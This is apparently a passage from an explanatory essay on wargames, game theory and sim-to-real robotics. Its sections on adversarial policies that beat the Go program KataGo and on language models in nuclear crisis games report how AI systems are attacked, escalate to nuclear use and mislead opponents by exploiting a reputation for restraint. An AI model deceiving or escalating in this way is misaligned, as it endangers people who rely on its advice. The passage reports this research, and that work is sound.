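Even a victory fairly won in the May game would soon have been out of date. The game was based on six carriers, but within days one of them was damaged in the Battle of the Coral Sea and another lost so many aircraft there that it could not sail. Yamamoto went ahead with four. The staff heard a report on the Coral Sea when they met for another game on 25 May, but apparently did not change the plan.

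The Americans were waiting because they had broken Japanese codes. The Japanese planners did not know this, but they could have prepared for the American carriers to arrive early without knowing why they might, just as Apollo's controllers could handle a computer alarm without knowing its cause.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million game set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. The command wanted to assess a new concept called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the opposing force. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained secret until the Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024.

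Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, with aircraft, missiles and ships. He expected Blue to intercept his radio traffic, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had his airfields signal to aircraft with lights. The day before the attack he had rehearsed it with about two thirds of the aircraft, and Blue had not reacted.

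The strike sank much of the American fleet. A retired officer with thirty years in surface warships worked out the damage from the simulation, but the controllers recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the controllers started from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

The original result had flaws as well. The officer later found that the linked simulations had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, and when he removed those hits, Blue lost one fewer ship. The exercise had also placed Blue's ships in the Gulf before play began. Rubel lists the loss of amphibious groups in exposed positions among the most common mishaps of Cold War games, so players' boldness may also have contributed. The strike therefore showed one way to lose a fleet, but not how likely that was.

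From 29 July the exercise director gave instructions to Red's chief of staff directly, bypassing Van Riper. His report describes what followed:

- Controllers had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy the batteries. They planned to switch off any that survived.
- Blue could not gather enough force to attack four defended islands, so the controllers arranged for the troops on two of them to surrender.
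- When Blue could not find Red's commander, the controllers supplied his location every day until a raid killed him on a date they had already chosen.
- The director refused Van Riper permission to use chemical weapons, although the threat of them was central to Red's strategy.

The organisers replied that the live exercises had to go on. Real troops and aircraft were taking part on a fixed schedule, and the simulation had to match what they did. In a message on 29 July, the controllers explained that Blue's force was "up against a real world event". They also would not let Red shoot down a transport aircraft, because they could not stop or change the computer run that tracked Blue's deployment. Hanson adds that the organisers accused Van Riper of exceeding his role, and that senior officials denied any undue influence. Blue's own commander, however, defended Van Riper's methods.

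The schedule justified restoring the ships and clearing a path for the paratroopers, since thousands of people would otherwise have wasted their training. But Blue's later success should not have counted as evidence for the concept. The controllers could have recorded the first strike as the result of the test and treated everything after it as training. In its own report, the command eventually conceded that it had constrained Red to the point where the ending was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory.

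Van Riper was a party to the dispute, and he could not see what Blue was doing. For example, he criticises Blue for making almost no effort to influence opinion, but controllers told him afterwards that it had made many and that the material had never reached him. His main complaint is much better supported, because he reproduces the controllers' messages.

### Signs that somebody steered the game

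Outsiders seldom watch a game, but they can ask for its records. Several things should make them suspicious:

- **The corrections all favour one side.** Umpires make real mistakes in both directions.
- **The original results are missing.** If the record shows only the final rulings, nobody can judge whether the changes were fair.
- **Red's freedom shrinks during play.** The rules for night fighting in Millennium Challenge changed twice in two days, and the last version let Blue start a land battle but not Red.
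- **The umpire answers to the author of the plan,** as Ugaki did.
- **Red does well, and the plan stays the same.** The Pearl Harbor games look more honest than the Midway ones mainly because a defeat led to changes.
- **The sponsor says that the game validated the plan.** A game cannot do that, even if nobody interfered.

None of these is proof, since a good plan may need no changes and an umpire may treat his superior's opponent fairly. Rubel suggests that a disinterested organisation run the game, or at least analyse it, and report directly to the head of the sponsoring body before the staff can soften the findings.

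A completely honest game is still only one sample. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good, winning 90 percent of games, or mediocre, winning 50 percent. After one win, the probability that it is good rises from 50 percent to only about 64 percent:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64

A single defeat can be more useful than a victory, because it may reveal a weakness that the planners can examine and fix. The Germans considered the outcome of any one game only an example and thought useful conclusions required several games. When they tested combat principles, they changed the commander of their own side several times so that the result would not depend on one person's decisions.

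Repeating a wargame with human players is expensive, which is one reason for interest in language models as players. But repetition only averages out luck and the habits of particular players. If the Germans had replayed their 1941 invasion game a hundred times with the same estimate of Soviet strength, every game would have left out the same 160 Soviet divisions.

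## Why adaptive opponents are harder to simulate than physical systems

Simulations of explosions can also repeat the same error in every run, but physicists can usually find it by measuring. The designers of Castle Bravo missed a second lithium reaction, but nobody had hidden it from them, and it would have released the same energy whatever they had planned to do about it. An enemy commander can hide plans from the modeller and change them in response to the other side's.

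Opponents respond to the plan. After Dieppe the Germans concentrated their defences around ports, so a planner who estimated the defences of 1944 from those of 1942 would have relied on observations that the raid had made obsolete. Opponents also hide what a modeller most needs to know. Before Midway, the Americans carefully concealed that they were reading Japanese codes. By contrast, physicists who lacked a measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse could build an accelerator and get one.

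A modeller's list of an opponent's possible moves is probably incomplete. Physical laws such as the conservation of energy rule out most of what a bomb might do, but nothing comparable limits an enemy's ideas. In the Millennium Challenge 2002 wargame, the Red team used couriers and signal lights to get round a force that expected to intercept radio traffic. A commander who knows that the other side is studying his habits can also keep to them until breaking them would give him an advantage.

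Past behaviour would be weak evidence of what an opponent will do even if nobody were trying to mislead. American weapons codes draw on more than a thousand nuclear tests, but there has been no nuclear war between states to observe, as Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Past crises involved different leaders, weapons and stakes, so they are hardly repeated measurements of the same thing.

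These difficulties apply mainly to an opponent's choices, and much less to facts such as range and supply.

### Two beaches and a good forecast

Suppose an attacker can land at beach A or beach B, and the defender has troops to guard only one. A landing succeeds only if the beach is unguarded. In past cases, defenders guarded A 80 percent of the time. A simulation that draws its defenders from this record will show B as the better choice, with an 80 percent chance of success. More runs will only make that figure more precise.

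But the defender may have the same record. If he foresees the recommendation, he guards B and the landing always fails. The attacker could anticipate this and choose A, but the defender might anticipate that too, and the record does not show how many steps ahead he will think.

The attacker can escape this by choosing at random. If he lands at A with probability *p*, and the defender guards A with probability *q*, then

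chance of success = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

When *p* is one half, this equals one half for every value of *q*. Any other *p* gives the defender something to exploit.

| Attacker's choice | Defender keeps to the old habit | Defender foresees the simulator's advice and guards B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Always B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

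Against a defender who has not changed his habits, the coin toss succeeds 30 percentage points less often than B. If these are the only two kinds of defender, the attacker does better with B when the chance that he faces the habitual one is above 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The attacker cannot calculate that chance from the 80 percent record and has to judge how the defender reasons.

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that a similar guarantee exists in every two-player game with a finite number of moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side can mix its moves to secure a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. The attacker can do this without knowing the defender's habits or intelligence, but he needs a complete list of moves and the result of every combination, and he has to keep the outcome of the coin toss secret.

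It is easy to misjudge how the possible results affect the right mixture. Suppose the ground behind B is so bad that a landing there succeeds only 60 percent of the time even when the beach is unguarded. The attacker should still choose B 62.5 percent of the time, because the defender has more reason to guard A. The success rate the attacker can guarantee falls to 37.5 percent.

Leaving a possible move out of the game does more damage. If the defender can also hold his troops inland, where they defeat a landing at either beach 60 percent of the time, the original coin toss succeeds only 40 percent of the time, even though the mathematics was correct for the game without that option.

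Many conflicts also fail von Neumann's other condition, that one side's loss is always the other's gain. In a nuclear crisis, for example, both sides would usually rather avoid a nuclear war. Game theory can then identify several stable outcomes without showing which one the leaders will reach.

### Beating Go programs that no human could beat

The board game Go meets all of von Neumann's conditions. Its rules are complete, both players see the whole board, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Go has far too many positions for anyone to calculate the perfect strategy, but programs can approach it through self-play, in which an AI system trains by playing against copies of itself. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned only this way, won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

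A program trained by self-play mostly faces opponents that play as it does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, against a different kind of opponent. They stopped KataGo from learning and trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97 percent of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be stronger than any human.

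The attacking program played Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it easily. Its main trick was to tempt KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a large ring, then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training, which protected it against the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 91 percent of games. The researchers then trained KataGo over repeated rounds against new attackers, and the last attacker still won 81 percent. Against a program with a different kind of neural network, an attacker won 78 percent. Most of the successful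 attacks were new versions of the ring trick, so the defences had stopped particular versions without removing the weakness.

These attackers could practise against an exact copy of their opponent as often as they liked, which an enemy general normally cannot do. A military plan is therefore less exposed, unless the enemy can obtain the simulator that produced it. Still, KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness, and the rules of a war are much less complete than those of Go.

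### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models can propose and respond to moves in ordinary language, so a designer doesn't have to list every option in advance. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. Several well-known experiments still give the models a list of options, because this makes the results easier to score.

In one of the most detailed simulations, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete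 surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about the change.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of all its games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
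| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win columns exclude games between copies of the same model. Panda and Reddie quote a higher rate of tactical nuclear use from the study, 95 percent of games. The table counts each player separately, so the two figures are compatible if theirs counts games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents pushed its less extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

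The models' forecasts of each other are more relevant to simulating an opponent, and they were often good in games without a deadline. Claude's forecasts in those games missed by an average of 85 points on a scale up to 1,000. GPT-5.2 was especially easy to predict because it was so restrained. It reached tactical nuclear use in only 17 percent of games without a deadline, but in every game with one.

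GPT-5.2's opponents kept relying on its earlier pattern. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

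As with the beaches, the record was accurate, but the conditions that produced it had changed. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint. But the same moves would fit a model that had planned nothing and behaves differently when it faces a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario.

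### Do these games measure the models or the rules?

Small changes in a simulation's design can make opponents much more peaceful. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear powers run by AI models, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border and let them set their own aims. Both sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides backed away again. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

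League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than anything in the models, may cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie had suggested that the cause is the training text. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Both explanations could be partly right if the training text shapes how a model pursues its objective.

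The evidence for the first explanation is limited because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. The studies also differ in more than the objective, since their players described moves freely while Payne's chose from a menu. But the objective is still the most obvious explanation for the change within League and Dawson's own runs. They propose a few hundred runs of one fixed model in one scenario, varying the objectives and the menu separately.

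Designers can also make model-run opponents more or less aggressive on purpose. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested a single small model in a wargame adapted from Rivera and colleagues, in which eight model-run nations choose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, cut the score by up to 48 percent.

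Elbaum and Panter find this reassuring, since a government could use the same methods to restrain a model that advises it. But if fifty words can halve the aggression of a model playing the enemy, the designer is in effect choosing how aggressive the enemy will be, and needs outside evidence to choose correctly.

Different designs have also led to different general conclusions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes model-run crises in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited and stalemates were common, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner. The RUSI author's own tabletop exercises produced results similar to those of the model-run crises, but they are a weak check on the simulation because both are the same person's work.

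*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test, with about 380,000 responses from eight models. It used 151 scenarios in many variations and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. GLM's nuclear choices were nearly all threats. Each scenario was a single multiple-choice question, so no model had to deal with an enemy's reply, and the percentages are not comparable with Payne's.

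All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it five times in a row in only about 44 percent of cases (0.85^5). But that model would give the same answer at least four times out of five in about 84 percent of cases, and the actual figure was 67 percent. The models probably answered some questions consistently and had no strong tendency toward one answer on others. A planner who asks a question only once can't tell whether the model would usually give the same answer.

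### Can a language model stand in for a human enemy?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) offers the most direct comparison between human players and language models. In its early version, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams in the same crisis. The two sets of responses agreed considerably but also differed significantly. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they can be.

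Payne also reports that the models in that study could not represent meaningful differences in opponents' characteristics. This is probably a worse flaw in a simulated enemy than a general bias towards aggression. A planner can correct for a bias if he knows its size, but he usually wants to know what one particular leader will do.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that models will ever replace people in matrix games, where players argue about what their moves would achieve. Human players hold grudges, forget things and think about survival. Payne's program imitated some of this by making old moves fade from a model's memory while keeping major betrayals vivid. But this general theory of forgetting does not show what a particular minister would forget.

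Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between AI models as wargames. In their view, wargames are for studying human judgement, and these games produce data about models. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help umpires and sort through the notes afterwards. League and Dawson reply that leaders will increasingly decide with the help of AI, so models' decisions are worth studying too. They agree, though, that games played only by models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight. Neither pair offers a reason to think that a model playing Russia predicts what Russia would do.

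In a 2026 game about a war in the Arctic, an AI played Russia against a human team representing NATO. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes the game as an experiment on the AI itself. The designers made the AI weigh objectives against escalation and allowed it one national decision per turn. Experienced players can judge whether such an opponent is challenging and plausible, but they can't confirm that the Russian government would make the same decisions.

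In *Position*, a paper with Mark Riedl, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for its intended use.

One reason is that a model can both write a player's orders and decide what those orders achieve. If the umpire model describes every patrol as a provocation, the crisis may escalate even though both players are trying to calm it. Matlin also warns of "decision laundering", which presumably includes a staff presenting a choice it had already made as the finding of a simulation. He accepts one use for open-ended games now, stress-testing models that might influence real decisions. Panda and Reddie's objection does not apply to that use, because the model itself is being tested.

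### Shaping and observing the enemy in 1944

Planners can also rely less on prediction. Suppose the attacker in the beach example has a spy who reports which beach the defender is guarding and is right 90 percent of the time. If the attacker lands at the other beach, he succeeds 90 percent of the time, whatever the defender's habits or reasoning, as long as the defender can't move his troops after the report. The attacker can also try to influence which beach the defender guards, and the Allies used both methods before Normandy.

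The southern part of the Fortitude deception gave the Germans evidence that a largely fictitious army group in south-east England, under General George Patton, was preparing to land near Calais. The Allies built dummy landing craft, broadcast false radio traffic and sent reports through German agents whom British intelligence controlled. This reinforced a belief the Germans already held, because Calais offered the shortest crossing and they expected the Allies to want a port.

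The deceivers needed the German command only to keep strong forces near Calais, so they did not have to model every decision it might make. Codebreakers could often check whether the deception was working, because they read some of the traffic between German headquarters and the reports of Hiroshi Ōshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. In late May 1944 Hitler told Ōshima that he expected the Allies to establish a bridgehead in Normandy or Brittany and then open the main front across the Strait of Dover. The Allies read Ōshima's account before the invasion.

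Feedback on what the Germans believed gave the deceivers some of the trial and error that the invasion itself ruled out. They released their story in small pieces over several months, so they could adjust or drop any piece that the Germans did not believe.

On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allied landings in Normandy, Juan Pujol, a double agent the British called Garbo, told the Germans that the landings were a diversion. The German command halted reinforcements heading to Normandy, including an SS armoured division, and kept much of its Fifteenth Army near Calais for weeks. It is hard to know how much Pujol's message contributed, because German commanders had other reasons to expect a second landing.

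Deception was risky because if the Germans had recognised the threat to Calais as false, they would have had good reason to look harder at Normandy. Allied intelligence was also incomplete. German units in France could often use telephone lines, which the codebreakers could not intercept, and the Allies largely missed the stronger division at Omaha.

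## Training machines in simulation: the gap between simulator and reality

Most robots do not face an adaptive enemy, so engineers can measure much of what matters, such as the friction of a floor, and put it into a simulator. Training there is also faster and safer, because a simulator can run thousands of robots at once without breaking any. A real robot gains experience only as fast as it can move, and its early mistakes can damage it or hurt somebody nearby.

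The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a controller, normally a neural network, learns by trial and error entirely inside the simulator. The controller takes in sensor readings and chooses an action. The simulator then computes what happens next and gives a reward, a number that is higher when the robot does what its designers want. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely.

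The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and how the same controller performs in the real world:

gap = | average score in simulation − average score in reality |

In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a controller performs in simulation and in reality, from the reality gap, which is the set of differences between the two environments. No simulator removes the reality gap completely, but a controller can perform equally well in both environments if those differences don't affect its task. A small performance gap doesn't by itself show that a controller works, since a robot that never moves will fail equally often in both.

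### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate in quick succession. To save computing time, simulators typically model contact at single points and use a simplified law of friction. A robot trained in such a simulator may drop objects it held securely in simulation.

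Simulated motors also differ from real ones. Most simulators deliver the requested force instantly, while a real motor lags and its gears have some play. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a robot may be weakest when it needs to accelerate hardest. The manufacturer's software also filters and limits commands before they reach the motor, often in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports that, for a small vessel trained to collect floating waste, better modelling of the actuators helped more than refining the simulated sensor noise, but cautions that priorities may differ for other machines.

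Many simulators represent sensor errors as random noise of a fixed size. Real noise depends on light, temperature and movement, and depth cameras often return nothing at the edges of objects. Driving simulators have similar trouble reproducing how laser beams reflect off different materials. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) sent Spot, a four-legged robot, to find everyday objects on a university floor. In early tests, blurred and distorted images made it miss things as large as wheelie bins.

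The same floor had glass walls that the robot did not detect, and an operator twice had to stop it from trying to walk through them. Simulators also tend to leave out wear, heat and much of what people do. These omissions are structural errors, as was leaving the unsynchronised power supplies out of the Apollo simulators.

### Why training finds a simulator's errors

A simulated score has two parts:

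simulated score = real score + simulator's error

Reinforcement learning increases total reward regardless of where the increase comes from, so if the simulator gives an action more reward than it deserves, training makes that action more common. A human planner may never come across the worst flaw in a model, but a training run of hundreds of millions of steps probably will.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues trained nine controllers to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point, each for 500 million steps in a simulator called Habitat. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, so a robot could slide around an obstacle and get credit for a path that went through it. Controllers learned to take these shortcuts, but the real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

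To measure the effect, Kadian and colleagues scanned three layouts of a real room and ran every controller on the same routes in the real room and in simulation, with 405 runs in each. Nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so the simulator was almost useless for choosing the best controller. With sliding turned off, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose this setting from 22 combinations because it best matched the real results of these same nine controllers, so the correlation for a new set of controllers would probably be somewhat lower.

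Finding this out took 40.5 hours of driving a real robot. The flaw is easy to reintroduce, because Habitat still allows sliding unless the user turns it off. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that one of several public programs it checked still trained and tested its controllers with sliding on.

### How small errors add up

Even a very accurate simulator can mislead over a long task. Suppose that in any situation, the simulator's probability for any possible next event differs from the real one by at most 0.001. Imagine a simulated and a real robot that start together and share their luck as far as possible, so that on each step the same thing happens to both with a probability of at least 0.999. The chance that they have parted at some point in *T* steps is then at most

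*T* × 0.001

Two robots that never part get the same result, so their success probabilities cannot differ by more than this limit. Over 100 steps the limit is 0.1, so a controller that succeeds in 95 percent of simulated runs will succeed in at least 85 percent of real ones. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 1, which is useless because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. A slightly tighter calculation (1 − 0.999^1000) gives 0.63, which is hardly more useful.

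This is a worst case because it assumes that every departure from the simulated path turns success into failure. Robots often do much better because they can detect and correct errors. A robot that drifts one centimetre per step ends up a metre off course after 100 steps if it never corrects itself, but stays within two centimetres if it removes half of its accumulated error before each step.

Feedback works less well if the simulator misrepresents it. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) describes a robot trained in simulation to guide an ultrasound probe using the probe's images. The paper's analysis showed that a constant error in the images mostly leaves the probe slightly off target. An error in how the images change as the probe moves is worse, because it weakens the correction. In the drifting example,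 suppose the real sensor registers only a tenth of the error that the simulated one did. The robot then removes 5 percent of its error on each step instead of half, and the error grows to 20 centimetres.

### Five remedies and the real data they need

The most direct remedy is to measure the real system. Engineers send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator until the movements match. This takes time on the robot, and the measured values change as parts wear. The measurements may also fit more than one explanation. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a block that is hard to push, either because it is heavy or because the table is rough. A simulator that assumes the wrong cause could predict the push correctly and still be wrong about lifting the block.

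Domain randomization means training across many randomly varied simulators so that the real world looks like one more variation. Engineers choose a range of values for friction, mass, delay, lighting and so on, and the training algorithm looks for the controller π that maximises

E[ J(π, θ) ], with θ ~ p

Here θ is one complete set of values, p is the distribution the engineers chose for θ, J is the controller's expected total reward in the simulator with θ, and E is the average over θ drawn from p. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* to train an arm to push an object to a target. Without any real-world training, the arm performed about as well in the real world as in simulation.

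In principle, domain randomization needs no real data, although engineers usually need some to choose sensible ranges. Training takes more computing because the controller needs longer to learn to cope with a wide range of values. The method also optimises average performance across the simulators, while the real world has only one set of values. A controller that succeeds in 95 percent of the simulators may therefore fail every time in the real world, if the real world resembles the other 5 percent.

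Domain randomization is weakest against effects that nobody varied. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a robot using controllers trained with the standard version walked well on uneven and slippery laboratory floors. It fell with every one of these controllers on a gym mat six centimetres thick, presumably because no combination of the varied settings resembled a floor that gives way. With controllers trained by disturbing the simulated joints directly, the robot crossed the mat every time. Those disturbances did not represent any particular cause, so they could prepare the robot for causes that nobody had listed.

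If no setting of the simulator matches reality, engineers can record real movements, compare them with the simulator's predictions, and train a second network to correct the difference. Researchers have used this method to account for the airflow around fast drones and the bending of a soft robotic arm. The recordings must include movements like the ones the robot will make, because the correction may be wrong for others.

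A controller can also adapt during use. In one method, a network trained in simulation infers conditions such as friction from the robot's recent movements, and the controller adjusts to them. This needs no real-world data in advance because the robot collects it in the first seconds of the real attempt. When the attempt can't be repeated, adaptation helps only if the robot can survive those seconds with a wrong estimate.

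The last remedy is to rebuild the simulator from real data. Kadian and colleagues scanned each room layout in about ten minutes with seven panoramic captures. Small defects in the copy can matter. Deleting 5 percent of the triangles in the scanned surfaces cut the correlation between simulated and real performance by 23 percent.

In *Fail2Progress*, Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) use simulation to help a robot learn from its failures. When an action does not have the predicted effect, their system roughly reconstructs the scene in simulation, generates many similar scenes, and retrains the robot's model on them. They simulate the extra data because a single failure is too little to train a large network, and letting the robot fail more often would be risky. The method still needs one real failure to start from, which an unrepeatable action does not allow.

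### OpenAI's robot hand

One of the best-known demonstrations of domain randomization is a five-fingered robot hand that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out without dropping the cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) describe the work in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. They first compared the real hand with the simulated one and found that the two outer joints of each finger moved differently in simulation. They added a simulated tendon and pulleys, then tuned the model to match recordings of the real fingers.

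Their main new idea was to widen the range of simulators automatically as the controller improved, starting from a single one. They tested this on an easier task, turning a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times in a row.

| Controller | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller, in its original tests | 43.4 | 18.8 |
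| The same controller after changes to the hand and simulator | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New controller, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New controller, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New controller, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each average for the real hand comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large. Given equal training time, the controller with automatic ranges did slightly worse in simulation but about five times better on the real hand, so anyone choosing by simulated scores alone would have picked the wrong controller.

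Randomizing the simulated camera images mattered just as much. Without it, the network that estimated the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees on simulated images but 129 degrees on real ones, which is roughly as bad as random guessing. With it, the errors were 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube about 60 percent of the time, but only 20 percent from the most difficult scrambles. In most experiments the cube contained sensors that measured how far each face had turned. The controller acted 12.5 times a second, or 1,000 times in 80 seconds. It often succeeded over that many actions despite being trained in a simulator with far from perfect contact physics, which shows how much feedback can achieve.

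### Walking and handling objects in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots can now walk over difficult ground with controllers that have had no real-world training. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a Unitree G1 robot crossed stepping stones, stairs, gaps and balance beams in 37 of 40 attempts. *SUGAR* (2026) reports between 6 and 9 successes out of 10 on each of six tasks, including carrying a box and sitting on a chair. A motion-capture system tracked positions during the *SUGAR* tests, which made sensing much easier than it would be outside a laboratory.

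Results for handling objects are more uneven. The best of five controllers in *AffordSim* (2026) averaged a 25 percent success rate over four tasks with a robot arm. It put a banana on a plate in 4 of 10 attempts and hung a mug on a rack in 1 of 10. Hanging had also been among the hardest tasks in simulation, so the low scores probably reflect task difficulty as well as the gap between simulator and reality.

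Some design choices matter far more on the real robot than in the simulator. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid to walk to an object and grasp it without using any real-world data, and the robot succeeded in 73.3 percent of real attempts. Replacing the network that processed its camera images with another popular one reduced success in simulation from 67 to 42 percent, but the real robot never completed the full task with the replacement. *HuGo* (2026) used language models to write control programs and tested the three with the best simulated results for each of two tasks, running each program 15 times on a real robot. The best program for each task succeeded in 93.3 and 66.7 percent of runs, respectively, but some of the others succeeded less often than they had in simulation.

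Training in more varied simulations can make a robot less dependent on familiar conditions. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares simulated demonstrations with real ones for training a humanoid. With 100 demonstrations of either kind, the robot did about equally well in the standard setting. With 800 simulated demonstrations that covered more arrangements of the robot, table and objects, it succeeded in 69 percent of attempts across five changed settings, compared with 23 percent with 100 real ones. Some of the gain may come from having eight times as many demonstrations, but large numbers are easier to produce in simulation.

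Engineers have more recently begun to replace or supplement the hand-written simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what a robot will sense after a given action. They can train it on recordings of real robots, so it may capture effects that nobody thought to program. Aljalbout and colleagues think world models could narrow the gap, but warn that they need a lot of data and perform poorly in new environments. Each prediction also becomes the input for the next, so errors build up in long forecasts.

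*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists failures and recoveries among the events that robot datasets rarely contain. A world model trained mostly on successes will probably be least reliable at predicting how things go wrong, which is what people preparing an unrepeatable action most need to know. The world model of the G1 robot on the balance beams had an easier task. Its predictions helped the controller choose the next movement, and new camera images kept arriving, so errors had little time to grow.

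### When a cruder simulator works better

More detailed physics does not always help. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to guide the legged robot Spot through a building it had never seen. A detailed simulator calculated the forces in the robot's legs 240 times a second. A crude one ignored the legs and moved the robot's body wherever the controller directed it, unless something was in the way.

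Controllers trained in the crude simulator reached their goal in all 15 real attempts, compared with 40 percent of attempts for those from one detailed simulator and about two thirds for those from another. One reason was that the crude simulator ran faster, giving a controller about ten times as much experience in less than half the time. The controllers from the detailed simulators had also adapted to the quirks of the simulator they trained in. In one test with another four-legged robot, a controller's success rate fell from 49.8 to 22.3 percent when the researchers moved the controller to a different detailed simulator.

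The crude simulator could ignore the legs because the real Spot comes with reliable walking software from its manufacturer. The controller only had to choose a direction and speed, and the simulator represented the walls and furniture relevant to that choice. Truong and colleagues accept that dexterous handling and walking still need accurate physics, because their outcomes depend on forces.

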